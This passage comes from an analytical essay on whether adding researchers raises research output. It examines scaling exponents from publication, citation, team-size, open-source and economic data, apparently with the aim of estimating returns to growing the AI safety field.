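Adding up many years of data causes a separate problem. Suppose ten people publish one paper each every year. After one year the group has 10 papers and 10 unique authors, and after 20 years it has 200 papers and the same 10 authors. Papers per author have risen twentyfold, although nobody has become more productive. On a log-log plot of papers against authors, the points form a vertical line, so the exponent is infinite.

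Some turnover makes the result look more plausible but no more correct. If one of the ten researchers leaves each year and a newcomer replaces them, after ten years the group has published 100 papers with 19 unique authors. The slope between the first year and the tenth is 3.6, even though the group's size and yearly output stayed constant.

Comparisons between subfields have the same problem if the larger ones are also older or keep their authors longer. For example, if one subfield has had 10 people for 5 years, another has had 20 people for 10 years, and each person writes one paper a year, the totals are 50 and 200 papers, which gives an exponent of 2. In any single year when both are active, the exponent is 1.

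Dong and colleagues found smaller exponents in single-year data than in cumulative data, and wrote that they did not yet know why. Accumulation is one likely reason. Another is that few people publish twice in the same narrow subfield within a year, so the counts of unique authors and author instances are almost the same. The single-year exponent should then be closer to the one for author instances, which is below 1. If so, the single-year exponents are too low as a measure of productivity, for the same reason that those for author instances are. Repeating the analysis over periods of two, five and ten years would show how fast the exponent rises as the period lengthens.

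The single-year exponents stayed fairly stable over several decades, except for a slight decline in physics. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the underlying mechanism has not changed. Stable exponents do not show that output per researcher held steady as science grew. If every subfield had doubled its papers per author between 1980 and 2010, the constant c would have doubled and β would have stayed the same.

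### People who publish nothing

Publication records include only people who have published. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, all of whom publish, and produces 200 papers a year. It then grows to 400 researchers, but only 200 of them publish, and it produces 400 papers a year. In the records, authors and papers both double, so β appears to be 1. But the number of researchers has quadrupled, so β is actually 0.5.

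Author counts miss people such as trainees who leave before their first paper, researchers whose projects fail, and employees of companies that keep results private. Leaving them out biases β only if their share changes as the field grows. Their share might rise if newcomers found it harder to get supervision or a good problem, and author counts would then hide falling returns.

### Citations rise faster than papers

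Citation counts suggest stronger increasing returns. Katz (1999), in *Self-similar science system*, found that citations scale with the number of papers with an exponent of 1.27 in data from British research sectors, OECD countries and the world. Katz (2016), in *What Is a Complex Innovation System?*, found similar exponents for research fields (1.28) and subfields (1.27), using papers published between 1984 and 2002. At these values, a field with twice as many papers gets about 2.4 times as many citations. Ronda-Pupo and Katz (2015), in *The Scaling Relationship between Citation-Based Performance and Scientific Collaboration in Natural Sciences*, found an exponent of 1.19 across 33 subfields. It was 1.20 for papers with several authors and 0.85 for papers with one.

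In all of this work, N is the number of papers, so the exponents don't directly measure the effect of adding researchers. Dong and colleagues found that in mathematics, the number of papers scales as the number of unique authors to the power 1.074, and citations scale as the number of papers to the power 1.059. The product of these exponents is 1.14, close to the 1.157 they found for citations against authors directly.

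The exponent also depends on how the analyst divides papers into fields. Katz sorted papers from 1997 and 1998 in three ways. Two put each journal in a single field and gave exponents between 1.19 and 1.27. The third let a journal belong to several fields, and the exponent fell to 0.96. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) argues that a linear relation is the better default when a change of definition moves an exponent from one side of 1 to the other, as with the urban carbon dioxide data. The subject codes in Dong and colleagues' data also overlap, and physics papers have 2.5 codes on average. This may be one reason their exponents for citations against papers (1.06 to 1.12) are lower than Katz's.

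Citation totals can rise without papers getting better, because every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, each with 30 references to other work in the field, for a total of 30,000 citations. If the field doubles and nothing else changes, there are 60,000 citations and the exponent is 1, regardless of the new papers' quality. If reference lists also grow by 20%, from 30 to 36, there are 72,000 citations and the exponent is 1.26, which is enough to produce Katz's result.

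Exponents measured over time are even less informative. Katz found that citations to all papers in the Web of Science, a large publication database, grew as the number of papers to the power 1.79. But any two quantities that grow exponentially follow a power law when plotted against each other, and the exponent is the ratio of their growth rates. Katz proves this and checks it against the data, in which citations grew at a rate of 0.023 and papers at 0.013, a ratio of 1.77. The number of papers would also follow a power law when plotted against the price of bread, provided both rose exponentially. A smooth power law between a field's headcount and its output is therefore no evidence that one caused the other.

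### Where the citations go in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a field can produce more papers than its researchers can make good use of. Overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on well-known papers to make sense of new ones, so authors tie their work to those papers. New ideas also arrive so fast that they compete for attention before any can spread. Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, which the Web of Science divides into 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

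In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The least-cited half's share of citations fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking and the next rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000.

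These results are compatible with Katz's exponents, because total citations can rise while most papers get a smaller share of them. With an exponent of 1.27, a tenfold increase in papers multiplies citations by about 18.6. If the less-cited half's share fell as it did in electrical engineering, that half's citations would rise only about 8.5 times, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.93.

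Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have a settled canon for reasons unrelated to size. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans hold subject and year fixed and find that a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing does. That is roughly a third of the increase of about 0.25 implied by the headline figures. Chu and Evans say they cannot directly rule out maturation as the cause. They also find that the same authors cite the top 0.1% of papers more often when their field is larger, so a change in who is writing cannot be the whole explanation.

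Chance could explain some of the rest. Through luck alone, yearly citations will typically vary by about 5, or 20%, for a paper that averages 25, and by about 50, or 2%, for one that averages 2,500. The leading papers in a small field therefore swap places more often, even if opinions about them are stable.

A field can also progress while its canon stays fixed. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure protein, has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that the field has progressed.

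Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, found similar patterns in 16 disciplines between 1980 and 2019, using a different database, OpenAlex. Citations became more concentrated, the list of top 50 papers changed less from year to year, and the average age of the papers that received 80% of citations rose by almost five years. But the share of papers without a citation after two years fell in every discipline, so researchers were still reading new work.

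Houssard and colleagues also built a simulation in which each reference has an 80% chance of going to an already cited paper, chosen in proportion to its past citations, and otherwise goes to a recent uncited paper. Faster growth in the number of papers was enough to concentrate citations and freeze the ranking, even when they compared literatures of the same size. They tested growth rates of up to 0.5 a year on a logarithmic scale, while the AI safety literature grew at about 0.73 a year on that scale between 2020 and 2025. They do not estimate how much of the real trend comes from growth rather than search engines or changes in publishing.

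Another simulation produces a different result for turnover. In *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), researchers can read only 120 papers and cite 40, while the literature grows from 200 papers to 800. Citations become more unequal, as Chu and Evans would expect, but the set of highly cited papers changes more often, because a larger literature contains more excellent papers to choose from. The correlation between a paper's quality and its citations falls from 0.95 to 0.74. If real fields behave this way, citation counts measure output less accurately as a field grows, which is another reason to distrust exponents calculated from them.

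### Whether large fields produce fewer new ideas

Chu and Evans's most direct evidence about progress comes from the disruption index. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (i), those that cite both it and its references (j), and those that cite only its references (k):

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A positive D means that more later authors cited the paper without its sources than with them, which supporters of the index take as a sign that it replaced earlier work. Chu and Evans's fitted curves give these shares:

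| Papers a year in the field | Share with D above 0 | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column, which is the share multiplied by the number of papers, is less discouraging than the percentages. Large fields still produce more highly disruptive papers than small ones, but far from proportionally more. The implied exponent is about 0.6 between the first two rows and 0.2 between the last two. If the index measured progress, a field that grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year would make less than twice as much progress.

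Several critics doubt that it does. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that the growing number of citations in the literature distorts the index. As reference lists get longer, a later paper is more likely to cite both a given paper and one of its sources, which lowers the given paper's D whatever it contains. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that changes in how scholars cite also confound the index.

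Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, criticize a different study, on scientists' age, that used the same version of the index as Chu and Evans. They point out that a paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers cite it, two of them without citing its references. When they ranked countries using that study's data, Iraq and Nigeria came first, with 57.5% and 56% of papers scoring above zero, compared with 26.9% for China. Countries with fewer authors and papers tended to score higher, although the correlation was weak (about −0.2). Larrègue and Gingras suspect that small or poorly funded research systems score highly because of what their authors cite, such as local work instead of international literature. Small fields may also have their own citation habits, so some of the fall from 49% to 13% could reflect differences in referencing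 rather than a shortage of new ideas.

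## Comparisons of teams, research groups and institutions

Publication records also list who worked together and where, so analysts can compare teams, groups and institutions within a field. Large ones usually produce more in total. It is harder to tell whether they produce more per person, because the records don't show how much time each person spent on the research.

### Citations per paper and per author

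Papers by larger teams get more citations. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, found that in science and engineering, two-author papers received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in 1960 and 1.74 times as many in 2000. The second column below gives their ratios for 2000, and the other two follow from it:

| Authors | Citations per paper (solo = 1) | Citations per author | Joint papers needed to match working alone |
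|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 0.52 | 1.91 |

Five-author papers get just over half as many citations per author as solo papers. Dividing by the number of authors assumes that a five-author paper takes five times as much work as a solo paper, but people in larger teams may spread their time over more papers. The last column avoids this assumption. If five people write 1.91 joint papers in the time each would need for one solo paper, they get as many citations together as they would separately. If they write five joint papers in that time, they get 2.62 times as many, and if they write only one, they get about half as many.

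In artificial intelligence, team papers had only 1.21 times as many citations as solo papers in 1996–2000. The average team had about 2.8 authors, so it would have needed to write about 2.3 papers in the time a solo author took to write one to match that author's citations per person.

Some of the extra citations probably come from a larger audience. Five authors have more colleagues and former students than one, and they can present the paper at more conferences. Self-citation explains only a little of the difference. When Wuchty and colleagues excluded self-citations, the advantage of teams fell from 3.10 to 2.87 in medicine and from 1.48 to 1.40 in computer science. Citations from the authors' friends and colleagues were still counted.

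Patents offer a rough check on whether teams' papers get more citations because they have a larger audience. Patent examiners add many of the citations to patents, and they have less reason than researchers to favour people they know. Patents by two to five inventors had only 4% to 13% more citations than solo patents in 1995. This suggests that audience size affects how often papers are cited, although patents may differ from papers in other ways.

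Solo papers also include more items that nobody would expect to be influential. In marine engineering, where only 13% of papers had more than one author, team papers received almost 25 times as many citations as solo papers. Many of the solo items were probably short pieces for trade readers, so a ratio like this is weak evidence of how much people gain from working together.

### Whether small teams do more original work

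Large teams may also do a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied the disruption index (D) to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. (Wu and colleagues left out uncited papers, which may be why solo authors do better here than in the averages above.)

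Wu and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of the decline in disruption as teams grow remained when they compared papers by the same scientist, so differences between the people who choose small and large teams explain only part of it. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The exceptions included computing, where researchers publish mainly conference papers, which the data don't include. Small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, so funding more small teams might not produce more disruptive work.

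Two groups of researchers disputed the main result in October 2026. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more papers and that long reference lists lower D. They randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until the lists were as short as those of solo-authored papers. Average disruption then rose with team size instead of falling.

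Huang and Xie also propose a new index, 1D, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. 1D is much better than D at separating Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that 1D gives high scores to work that extends earlier discoveries. (Wu also co-wrote the original study.) Of 511 Nobel Prize papers, 107 are classified as developing earlier work under D, but 106 of those are classified as disruptive under 1D. One of the 511 papers describes making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium soon after another team had made one from rubidium. It scores −0.55 on D and +0.61 on 1D.

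The formula for a single reference explains how this happens:

score = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

N is the number of papers that cite the paper, a is the number of those that also cite the reference, and b is the number that cite only the reference. If the reference has 100 citations and the paper has 1,000, the paper's score must lie between 0.80 and 0.91, even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the paper. If the paper has 20 citations, its score lies between −0.20 and 0.17. A highly cited paper therefore scores well against all its much less cited references, whatever it contributed. Since larger teams get more citations, some of the rise in 1D with team size may reflect citation counts. The same effect would help 1D identify prize-winning papers.

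Lin and colleagues also compare papers with the same number of references and find that papers by teams are more likely than those by solo authors to fall in the lowest 5% for D. This supports the claim that large teams do more work that builds closely on earlier papers, but not that they do less disruptive work, since they could do more of both.

The dispute is about the average paper, so neither side measures output per person. Even if 1D is right, a rise from 0.19 to 0.25 is small compared with a tenfold increase in authors, and the ten people might have written more papers separately. Growing a field also has little effect on team size. In science and engineering, Wuchty and colleagues found that doubling the number of researchers in a subfield is associated with teams only 2% larger.

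### Research groups and their leaders

A research group, usually one leader and several junior members, produces many papers, so its headcount measures labour better than the author list of one paper. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 group leaders in UK biology departments to ask how many people worked for them. They used the answers of 398 leaders who had been at the same university for five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including the leader, and had published 22 papers in those five years.

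On log-log axes, the number of papers rose with group size at a slope of 0.57 (standard error 0.06). At that slope, a group twice as large publishes 1.48 times as many papers, or about a quarter fewer per person. Group size explained less than 20% of the variation in the number of papers.

The cause does not seem to be that large groups work inefficiently. On ordinary axes, a straight line fits the data about as well as a curve:

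papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

Each additional member goes with the same 1.9 papers, whether the group is small or large. Output per person falls because the 10.1 papers associated with the leader are spread over more people:

| Group size, including the leader | Papers in five years | Papers per person | Effective exponent (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0.32 |
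| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 0.82 |

By this formula, one group of 14 produces about 35 papers, while two groups of seven together produce 43. The exponent is 1 if a field doubles by adding groups of the same size, each with an equally good leader, and lower if it adds only junior members.

The 10.1 papers may not be what a leader would write alone, because leaders also put their names on papers from collaborations with other groups, and the papers in the sample had 9.3 authors on average. But when Cook and colleagues counted only papers with the leader as first or last author, the slope was almost the same (0.56), so outside collaborations probably don't explain the result. They add that their data cannot rule out that leaders contribute less in larger groups.

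A more serious problem is that the study measured group size on a single day but counted papers over five years. Groups gain and lose members, so a one-day headcount contains random error, which flattens the estimated slope. If a fifth of the variation in log group size were temporary, the corrected slope would be about 0.71 instead of 0.57.

Larger groups published slightly better-cited papers. The slopes were 0.10 for the impact factor of the journals (their average citations per paper) and 0.12 for yearly citations per paper. Cook and colleagues describe these as diminishing returns too, but both are averages per paper, so even a slope of zero would mean that total citations keep pace with the number of papers. Adding 0.12 to the exponent of 0.57 for the number of papers gives roughly 0.69 for total citations, still well below 1.

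Output also varied with the type of junior member. Each postdoctoral researcher was associated with 3.48 more papers over five years, and each PhD student with 1.53 more. A group that doubles by taking on students will therefore look less productive than one that doubles by hiring postdocs, even if size itself has no effect.

A junior member adds about 19% as many papers as a leader (1.9 against 10.1). This fits Cook and colleagues' estimate that funding more, smaller groups would increase output for the same money unless a junior member costs less than 20% as much as a leader. They doubt that junior staff are that cheap in the UK, but warn that appointing more leaders would probably lower the leaders' average quality.

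Cook and colleagues cite earlier work from Germany, France and Mexico that also found diminishing returns, and two other earlier papers that found output was roughly proportional to group size.

### Universities, companies and other institutions

Diminishing returns within groups can disappear at the level of an institution, because institutions grow partly by adding groups. Burghardt and colleagues tested this on almost ten million papers in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology. Across institutions of different sizes, the number of papers was proportional to the number of researchers, with an exponent of almost exactly 1.0. The exponent stayed there over time for both single-year counts and cumulative totals, so the result does not depend on adding up many years of authors and papers.

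When Burghardt and colleagues followed each institution as it grew, the exponents also centred on 1.0, but varied between institutions. To test whether this variation was only noise, they built artificial data by giving every institution the same exponent and shuffling the real deviations from the fitted lines. The real exponents varied more than the artificial ones, so some institutions do produce more papers per researcher as they grow, and others produce fewer.

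Collaborations, meaning pairs of people who have written a paper together, grew faster than the number of researchers, with an average exponent of about 1.2. If an institution doubles in size, it has 2.3 times as many collaborations, or 15% more per researcher. Burghardt and colleagues attribute this to larger teams. A paper with two authors creates one pair and a paper with four creates six, so the number of pairs can grow faster than the number of researchers even if papers per researcher stay the same.

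There is weak evidence that more collaboration improves papers. In physics, institutions whose external collaborations grew faster had somewhat more influential papers (a correlation of 0.27). The correlation was 0.19 in sociology and was not significant in computer science or mathematics.

In these data, every institution gets full credit for a joint paper. If larger institutions do a greater share of their work with outsiders, the paper counts overstate their own researchers' contribution, and the true exponent is a little below 1.

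### Why cities seem to do better

Research on cities reports increasing returns much more often. *The Scalability, Efficiency and Complexity of Universities and Colleges* (Taylor, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exponent of about 1.15 for how patents, wages and most other economic measures scale with population. With that exponent, a city ten times as large has about 14 times as many patents, or 41% more per inhabitant.

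Researchers who study cities measure size by population because they want to explain the city as a whole. They usually theorise that people become more productive through contact with many others, including customers, suppliers and neighbours as well as fellow inventors. Using population also lets them compare wages, patents and crime on the same scale. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) argue that per-capita rankings mix the general effect of a city's size with how well that particular city is doing.

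Dividing a city's output by its population doesn't measure the productivity of its researchers, because large cities also have more inventors per inhabitant. In the American patent data, this accounts for essentially all of the increase in patents per inhabitant with city size. Outside research, *Understanding urban concentration of complex manufacturing activities in China* similarly found that employment in most manufacturing sectors grows faster than a city's population.

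Measuring a university's size by student numbers raises a similar problem. Taylor and colleagues found that research spending at American public research universities grows faster than enrolment. But larger universities may employ more researchers per student, and spending is an input to research, not an output.

Nomaler and colleagues also found that the largest American cities publish much less than their scaling formula predicts, which they interpret as a sign that these cities are relatively unattractive places for research. *Urban Scaling and the Production Function for Cities* explicitly avoids claiming that scaling causes productivity.

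### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects record every change to their code, so analysts can see who was working at any time. Sornette and colleagues found rising returns, on average, in 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. In 2016, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer found falling returns, but they used only popular projects with more than 50 active developers.

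Project size explains some of the difference. Sornette and colleagues found the strongest returns in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers, and the exponent fell towards 1 in larger ones. But the method of counting people also matters. When Gut and Goldman tested the same projects with two counting methods, they found rising returns with one and falling returns with the other.

Sornette's team counted only developers who made a commit (a saved change to the code) within a five-day window. This can produce an exponent above 1 even if a project never gains a member. Suppose 20 developers each commit at random times, on average once every ten days. In a typical five-day window, about eight of them are active and they make ten commits in total. If all 20 then commit twice as often, perhaps because a release is due, about 13 are active and they make 20 commits. Output has doubled while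 the number of active developers has risen by a factor of 1.6, so the fitted exponent is about 1.46.

Scholtes's team counted everyone active in the previous 295 days, because a developer who has been absent that long has only a 10% chance of returning. Including inactive members can bias the exponent in the opposite direction. Suppose a small project has 10 members, 5 of them active in a given week, and a large one has 100 members, 15 of them active. If each active developer makes four commits, the small project produces 20 and the large one 60. The exponent is 1 when N counts active developers, but 0.48 when N counts all members.

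*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* reports that Scholtes's team found commits per member scaled as team size to the power −0.75, and commits per active developer as team size to the power −0.24. This implies that the number of active developers grew roughly as the square root of team size. About two-thirds of the decline per member therefore comes from a larger share of members making no commits in a given week, and the rest from fewer commits per active developer.

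Neither method measures the effect of hiring. The five-day count leaves out people whose attempts produced nothing, and the 295-day count includes a volunteer who fixed one bug in the spring as a full member. Hours worked would be a better denominator, but open-source projects rarely record them.

Some evidence suggests that coordination causes part of the decline. Scholtes's team used changes to other people's code as a sign of coordination, according to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019). In projects where productivity fell faster with team size, the number of colleagues whose code each developer had to change also grew faster. Gut and Goldman cite later work in which a higher share of such changes went with lower productivity. Project age may explain part of this, since older projects have more of other people's code to revise.

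Even if small groups have rising returns, the field they belong to may not. Sornette and colleagues show this for a city made up of separate groups, each with the average exponent they found in software, 4/3. Suppose the share of groups with more than g members is proportional to g^(−z), so a higher z means fewer very large groups. If z is below 1, a few giant groups dominate and the city's exponent is also 4/3. If z is between 1 and 4/3, the city's exponent is 4/3 divided by z. Sornette and colleagues cite a z of about 1.25 for American companies, which gives 1.07. If z is above 4/3, total output is linear, because growth mostly adds small groups.

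### Selection into large groups

All these comparisons treat size as the cause and output as the effect, but successful groups also attract money and applicants. Suppose output within any group grows as N^0.7, and a group with twice the underlying productivity attracts eight times as many people. Productivity then grows as N^(1/3) across groups, so the fitted exponent will be 0.7 + 1/3, or about 1.03. An analyst would conclude that returns are constant, although every group has diminishing returns.

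Large institutions may have become common without being better places to do research. In Burghardt and colleagues' model of how institutions grow, large institutions hire more people because they have more prestige and resources. The model reproduces the real distribution of institution sizes even though it doesn't include researchers' productivity.

Following the same institution over time removes permanent differences between institutions, such as a famous name or a good location, but not temporary ones. If a university wins a large grant, it may buy equipment and hire people in the same year, and the fitted exponent will then include the effect of the equipment as well as that of the new people. The true effect of adding researchers to an institution may therefore be below the 1.0 that Burghardt and colleagues found.

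For single papers, researchers may save their largest collaborations for the most promising or best-funded projects. Wu and colleagues compared each scientist with themselves, which removes differences between people but not between projects. Huang and Xie make no causal claim for their result, and mention choice of topic, resources and selection into collaboration as possible explanations. In open-source software, volunteers may join projects that are already busy. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge survival bias, because their sample consists of projects that attracted activity.

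Selection usually makes large groups look better than they are, so it threatens findings of rising returns more than findings of falling ones. But it could have biased Cook and colleagues' slope of 0.57 in either direction. They counted papers from the years before they asked about group size, so groups that had grown because of past success would raise the slope. But if leaders of small, unproductive groups were less likely to answer their email, the small groups in the sample would be unusually good, and the slope would be too low.

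## Economic estimates of what added research effort buys

Economists avoid some of the problems with counting papers by measuring what research achieves, such as denser computer chips or higher crop yields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared such results with research effort for a range of industries, products and firms. In every case they examined, maintaining a given rate of improvement took ever more researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

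### Harder problems or crowded researchers

Chip researchers today start from a far denser chip than those in the 1970s did, so adding researchers may still speed up progress even though 18 times as many people produce the same rate of improvement. Measuring the effect of headcount would require knowing how fast chips would improve today with only as many researchers as in the 1970s.

In the economists' law of motion, progress stays steady only if the gain from extra researchers (N^λ) offsets the growing difficulty of the work (A^φ). Suppose chip density doubled 20 times over the period, which is a rise of about a millionfold. Then:

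18^λ = 1,000,000^φ

This makes φ about 0.21 times λ. If λ is 1, each doubling of density took about 16% more researchers than the one before.

Unless researchers have no effect at all (λ = 0), φ has to be above zero, so the chip data are evidence that the research got harder. They say much less about λ, because different values of λ only divide the eighteenfold fall in output per researcher differently between difficulty and crowding:

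| λ | Fall due to harder problems | Fall due to crowding | Effect of doubling researchers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18-fold | none | Progress is 100% faster |
| 0.75 | 8.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 68% faster |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold | 41% faster |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 10-fold | 15% faster |

Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at about 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, assuming that λ is 1. Their estimate also uses a loose definition of a researcher. Erdil and colleagues explain that Bloom's team counted researchers by dividing the country's investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates, so a laboratory that buys an expensive microscope counts as having hired several people.

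Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. They point out that research has to produce ideas and those ideas then have to raise output, so growth could slow at the second step, for instance because large firms use their market power to restrict production. They matched patents to almost all American firms and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input has risen, while firms' growth has slowed for reasons unrelated to their patents.

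In a 2025 draft, Fort and colleagues also estimated a longitudinal exponent, which measures how a firm's patents respond when its own research spending grows. It rose from 0.26 in 1977–1981 to 0.48 in 2012–2016. A firm that doubled its accumulated R&D spending would have had 20% more patents in the earlier period and 39% more in the later one. Returns within firms thus improved but remained well below proportional. However, the exponent for patents weighted by their estimated market value fell, so the additional patents may have been worth less to the firms.

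AI safety has a similar gap between ideas and results. If researchers invented better monitoring methods every year but AI companies adopted few of them, a measure based on how safely companies run their systems would understate how productive the research was.

### Estimates of the parallel-effort exponent

Other economists have estimated the exponent λ directly. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which Erdil and colleagues cite, found an average of around 0.2. Some growth models use 0.75. A sixteenfold increase in effort makes progress 1.74 times as fast if λ is 0.2, and eight times as fast if it is 0.75.

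Erdil and colleagues solve the law of motion for the level of knowledge A, and their solution implies that reaching any given level takes a fixed total of N^λ, summed over the years, where N is the number of researchers. Doubling a constant headcount therefore divides the remaining time by 2^λ. A goal that would take the current researchers ten years would take twice as many people 8.7 years if λ is 0.2, or 5.9 years if it is 0.75. The harder-ideas exponent φ affects how long the work takes, but not the proportion by which doubling the headcount shortens it.

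The right figure for AI safety may not be 0.2. The meta-analysis found some evidence of publication bias, and if journals prefer clearly positive results, the true average is even lower. But estimates tend to be higher when economists measure effort by labour rather than by other resources, and labour is closer to what people mean by adding researchers.

Wages may explain part of the difference. Suppose a country doubles its research budget, and competition for staff raises researchers' pay by 20%. The budget then buys only 67% more researchers. If progress responds to the number of researchers with an exponent of 0.5, it will seem to respond to spending with an exponent of only 0.37. The same could happen in a small field where several funders compete for the same few experienced people.

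Estimates also tend to be lower when the sample includes only rich countries. They tend to be higher when economists use instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in research effort that progress did not cause. Because estimates vary this much between methods, the average of 0.2 does not describe research in general, let alone a young field like AI safety.

### Why the data often cannot identify λ

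The simplest way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. From 1948 to 2014, American total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. This ratio estimates λ/φ, but not λ or φ separately. A λ of 1 with a φ of 3.65 would produce the same steady growth as a λ of 0.2 with a φ of 0.73. The same growth could also occur with a λ of 0, if productivity grew at a constant rate regardless of what researchers did.

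Erdil and colleagues estimate the exponents separately by adding random variation to the law of motion and finding the values that make the observed history most likely. This works only if effort and knowledge don't always move together. In the American data the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. A test of whether λ differs from zero gave a p-value of 0.13, so it doesn't rule out that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect.

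This reflects the limits of the data more than the nature of research. The same estimate is also compatible with strongly rising returns. These figures don't rule out the view that researchers drive productivity, but they add little support for it.

Computer chess provides a better test. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers have improved it continually since 2013. Erdil's team converted its gains in playing strength into computing efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a new version needs to play as well as an old one. For effort, they used the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, the project's main platform for testing changes. The number of tests went up and down enough to separate the two exponents:

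| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| φ | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| λ/φ | 0.83 | 0.15 |

With these values, doubling the number of tests makes progress 31% faster. The p-value for λ = 0 was 0.004, so effort probably mattered. Dividing the growth rates would have given a λ/φ of 2.4, almost three times too high, because that shortcut is reliable only when both series have grown steadily for a long time or λ is large.

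The chess result has two weaknesses as a guide to hiring. Developers may run more tests when they think improvements are within reach, and Erdil's team found no way to correct for this. The input is also the number of tests rather than the number of people. A programmer with more computers can run more tests, so 0.39 may be closer to the return on computing power than to the return on programmers.

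Erdil's team did use people as the input in four other areas of software, counting the unique authors who published papers. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The central estimate of λ was 1.41, but the 90% interval ran from 0.29 to 6.02. Because there is only one overall growth rate to estimate from, much of the answer depends on the analyst's starting assumptions.

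### Whether newcomers are as able as earlier researchers

Output per person can also fall because a growing profession recruits less able people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled.

Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than those who stayed. Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who switch are close to the margin between the two kinds of work, so they take these lower earnings as evidence that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. The abstract of a later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, again reports that average ability halved. After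 adjusting for this, the decline in research productivity is half as large as earlier work suggested.

In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu check the result against test scores and patents. Scientists and engineers in a survey cohort that began in 1997 scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in a cohort that began in 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 43% fewer citations, adjusted for patent year, than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able, and that their data cannot fully separate the two.

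If the share of people in research triples and their average ability halves, effective research effort per worker in the economy rises by only 50%. This is equivalent to effort growing with the share of researchers raised to the power 0.37. An economist who measured effort by the number of researchers would see strongly diminishing returns, even if nobody duplicated work and the problems had not become harder.

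The figure does not apply directly to AI safety. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the decline mainly to the expansion of college education. Among graduates, selection into research slightly raised average ability, because a smaller share of them became researchers. The AI safety field is also small compared with the pool of people who could do the work, so it could grow several times larger without running out of equally able candidates. Its early members may have joined because they were unusually worried about AI, and higher pay or prestige could later attract people who are better at research. But average ability would fall if the most talented people had joined first, or if employers lowered their standards to fill posts quickly.

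Unlike the loss from harder problems, the loss from selection stops growing once the field no longer expands into a less able pool.

### Equipment and computing power

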